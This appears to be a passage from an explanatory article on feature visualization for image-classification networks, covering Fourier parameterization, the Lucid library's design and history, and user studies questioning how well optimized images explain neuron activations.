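So changing coordinates has the same effect as multiplying the pixel gradient by MMᵀ. For two pixels, let u control their shared brightness and v the difference between them:

x₁ = 2u + v, x₂ = 2u − v.

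If the pixel gradient is (5, −3), the gradient with respect to u is 2 × (5 − 3) = 4, and with respect to v it is 5 + 3 = 8. A step in these coordinates changes the pixels by η(16, 0), the same direction as the (2, 0) that the Laplacian pyramid gave in the earlier example. Both methods strengthen the coarse part of the gradient, but the pyramid recalculates its scaling at every step, while M stays fixed.

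Every image that pixels can describe is still available, and the best image is unchanged. But the search takes a different path, so it may reach a different local maximum.

The article's choice of coordinates is the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. In photographs neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. If that correlation is the same everywhere in the image, the wave coefficients are uncorrelated, so the optimizer can treat them separately. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the parameterization as

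x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z),

where z holds one complex number per wave, w scales each of them, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. In ryanholbrook's *Optimization Visualization* (2021), whose code draws on Lucid, w is proportional to 1/f for a wave of frequency f. In an image 128 pixels wide, the broadest wave has a frequency of 1/128 and the finest along a row has a frequency of 1/2, so equal changes in their coefficients alter the broad wave 64 times as much.

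Colours need the same treatment, because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured the covariance matrix Σ of the three colours in the training images and factored it as Σ = LLᵀ. The optimizer works on three uncorrelated numbers c for each pixel, and the colour is Lc. Before a final rescaling, ryanholbrook's code uses

red = 0.26c₁ + 0.09c₂ + 0.02c₃

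green = 0.27c₁ − 0.05c₃

blue = 0.27c₁ − 0.09c₂ + 0.03c₃.

The first number sets brightness, the second trades red against blue, and the third mainly trades green against the other two. An equal step in c₁ changes the pixel over three times as much as one in c₂, so changes in brightness come more easily than garish colours. A sigmoid, an S-shaped function, then keeps every value between 0 and 1. In full, the image is

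x = sigmoid(L · F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)).

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert thought the resulting images were much better and developed faster. They added that a really fair comparison is hard, because each method has its own settings and the results depend on how well they are tuned.

They also couldn't tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to different images. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, so it might eventually reach the same images. But the new coordinates seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regularizer switched off, which suggests that they do change which images the search finds.

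Later work shows that the steering has limits. Fel and colleagues applied the method to a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, and found far more high-frequency energy in the results than in photographs, whatever transformations they used. They did not find this in the older VGG network. To solve the problem, they fixed the strength of each wave at its average over ImageNet photographs and let the optimizer change only the phase, which sets where the wave's peaks fall. This makes the old kind of noise impossible, rather than just slow to form. *VITAL* (2025) also uses real images, matching the distribution of the network's activations to the distribution those images produce.

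### One channel, several patterns

A clean image may still show only one of the things that excite a channel. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had addressed this by starting the optimization from averages of different groups of photographs. Mordvintsev introduced a method that needs no photographs, and Olah refined it. It optimizes several images together and rewards differences between them.

To compare images, it computes a Gram matrix for each one, a measure borrowed from artistic style transfer. The entry for channels i and j is

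G_ij = Σ a(x, y, i) · a(x, y, j), summed over all positions,

which is large when the two channels are active in the same places. The diversity term is the negative sum of the similarities between these matrices:

C = −Σ_a Σ_{b≠a} (vec G_a · vec G_b) / (‖vec G_a‖ ‖vec G_b‖),

where a and b run over the images and vec lists a matrix's entries as a vector. Take two channels and two positions. In one image both channels have an activation of 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so all four entries of G are 1. In another, each channel is active at a different position, so G has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The similarity is 2/(2 × √2), or about 0.71, although each channel is equally active in both images. Because G adds up over positions, moving a pattern across the frame hardly changes it. The images have to differ in how features combine.

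Generating diverse images changed the interpretation of one channel in layer 4a. Its single image showed two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mostly to fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon of similar colour and texture. However, pushing the images to differ can add unrelated features, such as eyes. The method also doesn't cleanly separate the types of object a channel responds to. For a channel that responds to balls, it did not produce one image of a football and another of a golf ball.

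Another channel, number 55 in layer 4e, produced images of cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network. They also tried random combinations of channels, which often gave interpretable images, but less often than single channels did. They had almost no idea how to choose better combinations.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues returned to the same channel and found that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which share no subtle feature. They called such neurons polysemantic and attributed them to superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons.

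In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) split some of GoogLeNet's polysemantic neurons into cleaner features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe activations using a few features at a time. Gorton also found curve detectors that are invisible when neurons are examined one at a time. Activation maximization also works on features from a sparse autoencoder, as in *SALVE* (2025), which still uses total variation and random transformations to keep out noise.

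## Lucid: how the notebooks became a library

Mordvintsev's 2016 notebook, *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, works well as a demonstration, but its code is awkward to extend. It has four rendering functions: `render_naive` for plain gradient ascent, `render_multiscale` for several image sizes, `render_lapnorm` for the Laplacian pyramid, and `render_deepdream` for photographs. All four start with the same two lines, which average the objective and use TensorFlow to get its gradient. Each then copies the starting image and runs its own loop, adding a rescaled gradient to the pixels at every step.

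Adding random rotations would have meant editing four loops, and combining DeepDream with the Laplacian correction would have required a fifth function. The objective was already easy to swap because every function took it as an argument. But the image was always a grid of pixels that the loop changed directly, so the code could not optimize the Fourier coefficients of the 2017 article instead.

### One loop with replaceable parts

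Lucid has a single loop, the renderer, and puts most of what varied between the four functions into separate parts. Lucid's tutorial lists three: objectives (what to maximize), parameterizations (how to describe the image) and transforms (which changes the image should withstand). There is also a "model zoo", a collection of trained networks that are ready to load. The renderer looks for the numbers z that maximize

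E_τ[ O(N(τ(P(z)))) ],

where P turns z into an image, τ is a random transformation, N is the network, and O picks out the activation of interest. Backpropagation can carry the gradient through all of these steps, so the same loop works whichever versions the user chooses.

The shortest call in the tutorial is `render_vis(model, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")`. It works like this:

1. The model is GoogLeNet, which earlier lines loaded from the model zoo under its other name, InceptionV1.
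2. The text in quotation marks is shorthand for `objectives.channel("mixed4a_pre_relu", 476)`, the mean activation of channel 476 in layer mixed4a. As in the 2016 notebook, the code reads activations before the network sets negative values to zero.
3. The call doesn't specify a parameterization, so the renderer uses the default. It starts with random Fourier coefficients for an image of 128 × 128 pixels, converts them to pixels, and turns the decorrelated colours into valid red, green and blue values.
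4. The call doesn't specify transforms either, so the renderer applies a standard set of small random changes at each step.
5. The network processes the changed image, and the optimizer adjusts the coefficients in the direction that raises the objective.
6. After 512 steps, the renderer prints the score and shows the image. In the published tutorial the score is 1,151.

The images in the 2017 article ran for five times as many steps, which makes their colours more saturated.

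Lucid's interpolation notebook uses this design to blend two channels across a row of five images. It adds the channels' objectives in different proportions, from all of the first to all of the second. Each image starts from its own noise, so an eye may appear in one corner of one image and somewhere else in the next, which makes the effect of the blend hard to see. The notebook solves this by changing the parameterization so that each image is the sum of its own Fourier image and several coarser images it shares with its neighbours. Large shapes then tend to stay in place. In one result, a yellow swirl in the top left corner gradually turns into an eye.

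### What the scores mean

Lucid's tutorial also changes one part at a time and prints the score after 512 steps.

| Channel in layer mixed4a | Setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 476 | No transformations | 2,420 |
| 476 | 2-pixel jitter | 1,853 |
| 476 | Padding, two rounds of jitter, scaling and rotation | 1,196 |
| 2 | Pixels | 809 |
| 2 | Fourier coefficients and decorrelated colours | 1,191 |

The full set of transformations scales the image to between 80% and 119% of its size and rotates it by −10 to 9 degrees. Small angles appear in the list many times, so about 69% of the rotations are between −2 and 1 degrees.

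These transformations halve the score, although their purpose is to make the image clearer. Suppose image A produces an activation of 10 at one exact alignment but only 1 when shifted by a pixel, while image B produces 6 in both positions. A scores higher without jitter, but if jitter shifts the image half the time, A averages 5.5 and B averages 6. The fine patterns that *Feature Visualization* likens to optical illusions for neural networks behave like A. Averaging over transformations can't raise the best possible score, because an average can't exceed the score at the single best alignment.

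The comparison for channel 2 differs in that only the parameterization changes. Pixels and Fourier coefficients can describe the same images, so the higher score means the search got further in 512 steps. Other parameterizations do restrict the image. In the interpolation notebook, a shared 8 × 8 grid of colour values, enlarged to full size, scored 363, while a shared full-size image scored 6,464 on the same objective.

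Each figure comes from a single run with a random start. Across the two notebooks, three runs for channel 476 with equivalent default settings gave 1,151, 1,235 and 1,281, a spread of 130. The differences in the table are larger than that, so they probably aren't due to chance. But the notebooks don't repeat the runs that omit transformations or use plain pixels, and those results could vary more.

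### Release and authorship

According to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, Lucid's GitHub repository dates from January 25, 2018. Olah and Satyanarayan announced the library on March 6, along with a new Distill article and Colab notebooks that let readers reproduce its images in a browser.

The page for *Feature Visualization*, published in November 2017, also names Lucid and links to its code. But the page links to the March 2018 article too, so someone must have edited it after publication. It therefore doesn't prove that the library was public, or even had its name, in 2017. An early version of Lucid's README, the repository's introductory file, lists notebooks only for the 2018 article, and a later version includes notebooks for the 2017 article.

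Both Distill articles include a statement of who did what. According to the 2017 statement, Mordvintsev wrote the code on which all the experiments were based, and had already published some of it. He, Olah and Schubert then refined it into Lucid, with Mordvintsev and Olah introducing "particularly important abstractions". The 2018 statement names the same three as the library's main authors. It also credits Olah with most of the code for attribution and matrix factorization, two techniques used in that article, and Schubert with the distributed system that generated the article's diagrams. Neither statement says who came up with Lucid's division into objectives, parameterizations and transforms.

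### The first published use

A picture of what a channel detects doesn't show whether the channel matters for a particular photograph. Olah, Satyanarayan and five co-authors addressed this in the Distill version of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They sorted the activations at one position in a photograph by size and put Lucid's image for each channel beside its activation, so a reader sees a floppy ear or a dog's snout instead of an index such as 538. They called this pairing a semantic dictionary.

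They then estimated how much each channel contributed to a class score S:

contribution of channel i ≈ aᵢ · ∂S/∂aᵢ.

If a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4, and each extra unit of activation raises the "Labrador retriever" score by 0.5, the channel's estimated contribution is 2. This is a linear approximation, so it can be wrong when channels interact. Since a layer has hundreds of channels, the researchers also used matrix factorization to group channels that tend to be active together, which left a few groups, each with its own picture.

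"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" discusses whether readers should trust these displays. It says that semantic dictionaries depend on neurons having a fairly consistent meaning and on feature visualization showing that meaning accurately. The researchers thought many GoogLeNet neurons met this standard, based on their own inspection of optimized images and photographs. They had not tested whether other people could use the images to predict anything.

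### What became of the code

Lucid was never updated to support TensorFlow 2. A later version of its README calls it "research code, not production code" and says that volunteers maintain it. The notebooks used a Colab command to switch to TensorFlow 1, but Colab has since dropped that command, so they no longer run there unchanged.

The last release listed on the *lucid 0.3.10* page of PyPI, the main index of Python packages, seems to date from 2021. The repository last changed in February 2023, and by January 2025 its owners had archived it, making it read-only. A few people still install the package; Ecosyste.ms' *lucid* page counted 398 downloads in a month in 2025.

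Lucid's design survives in Lucent, a version for PyTorch, another neural-network framework. Lim Swee Kiat made the original adaptation, and Tom Lieberum later documented and extended it. Lucent's introductory example is the same `render_vis` call for channel 476, and its documentation credits Lucid's source code for the function that computes the wave frequencies.

### Testing the images on people

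If an image shows what a channel detects, someone who studies the image should be able to predict which photographs will activate the channel. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with GoogLeNet and the 2017 method in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed ten people nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that had the opposite effect. They then showed the participants two new photographs and asked which one strongly activated the channel.

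Participants were right 82% of the time with optimized images, where guessing would give 50%. With ordinary photographs as the examples, they were right 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 72% of the time with optimized images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. The channels presented in the 2017 article as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones, so selective presentation doesn't seem to explain the images' reputation.

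The photographs had an advantage, since the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that the point of such explanations is to understand how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable, but the task also barely tests the main argument for optimized images, which is that they separate the feature a channel detects from whatever usually appears with it. If a channel detects dogs' muzzles and all nine examples show dogs, a participant can pick the photograph with a dog without knowing which part of the dog matters.

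In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether feature visualizations help people understand what causes a channel to activate. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a plain 90 × 90-pixel square covering a different part. In one copy, they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. If the channel responded to a muzzle, for example, someone who knew this would choose the copy in which the muzzle was visible.

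The study had 323 online participants, with 50 in each of the five main conditions.

| Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and optimized images | 66–67% |

Optimized images helped by only about seven percentage points, no more than photographs did. People who saw no examples still beat chance, probably because they guessed that the main object in a photograph matters. Two of the researchers also took the test, and their results were similar to those of the online participants. So the experiment showed no sign of the special causal insight that supporters of optimized images had claimed. Photographs were not superior either, which suggests that part of their lead in the earlier study came from the easier matching task.

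### Whether the network treats them like photographs

People might struggle with an accurate image just because it looks strange, so Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined the network's activations instead of testing people. They made an image for each of GoogLeNet's classes, ran it through the network, and measured how closely the activations it produced in each layer matched those produced by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane.

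The optimized images' similarity scores stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that an image made for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The scores rose only in the last third. Some difference is expected, because an image meant to isolate what activates a neuron should leave out background objects such as sofas and carpets. But the gap extended into layers that detect parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should share features with real cats. The test covered only class neurons, so the result may not hold for the middle-layer channels that most of Lucid's images show.

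Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations no longer reflect how it processes photographs, with almost no loss of accuracy. They concluded that an outside auditor shouldn't rely on the visualizations alone.

Their third argument is mathematical. Knowing where a function is largest says little about its values elsewhere. Take two neurons with two inputs between 0 and 1:

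a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ and b(x) = 6x₁ + x₂.

Both have their maximum of 7 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualizations are identical. But for the input (1, 0), a gives 3 and b gives 6, so we can't even tell from the visualization whether the output is closer to the maximum or the minimum. In the two-pixel example of the 2009 method, we could work out the weights from the best image, but only because we knew that the neuron was linear and had fixed the image's length. Geirhos and colleagues proved similar results for several broad classes of functions, including neural networks in general.

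Although the proof rules out a guarantee, feature visualization can still be useful in practice. Participants in both experiments made better predictions with the images than without them, so the images carry some information about trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, and recommend using feature visualization to generate hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at photographs as well. The 2017 article had also said that feature visualization would never be enough alone. All three studies share several authors, including Geirhos, Zimmermann and Wieland Brendel, so confirmation from an unrelated group would make the case stronger.

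### Feature visualization in 2025 and 2026

Feature visualization is also harder to apply to newer networks. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) attributes the method's limited adoption to its reliance on tricks and the difficulty of scaling it to deeper networks. As a remedy, it proposes Fel and colleagues' method, which fixes each wave's strength. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* still describes vision transformers as hard to visualize, partly because they lack the built-in spatial structure of convolutional networks.

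Geirhos and colleagues saw two ways forward, either building networks with a more predictable structure or abandoning activation maximization. *VITAL*, by Ada Görgün, Bernt Schiele and Jonas Fischer, takes the second. It starts with photographs that strongly activate a neuron, or photographs of a class, and records the activations they cause in several layers. It then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution.

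The method compares two distributions by sorting them. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the new image, and 2, 9 and 4 in the reference photograph. The largest value in the image should match the largest in the photograph, the second largest should match the second largest, and so on, so the targets are 9, 2 and 4. The mean squared error is (16 + 1 + 1)/3 = 6, and gradient steps reduce it. An image that repeats a dog's eye twenty times would have far too many high activations, so the method discourages the repetition that was common in earlier visualizations.

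Photographs can also add irrelevant background, such as grass in the image for a beak neuron. *VITAL* tries to prevent this by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the chosen neuron, so the result depends on how good that estimate is. The weighting matters because this method departs from the 2017 article's principle that everything in the picture should come from the network under study.

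*VITAL*, by Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, tested five networks, including two vision transformers, and people in its user study found its images easier to understand. Its standard baseline was the Fourier method that Lucid made widely available, which mostly produced repetitive patterns on the newer networks. The 2026 paper by Zhou, Luo and colleagues also favours staying close to natural images.
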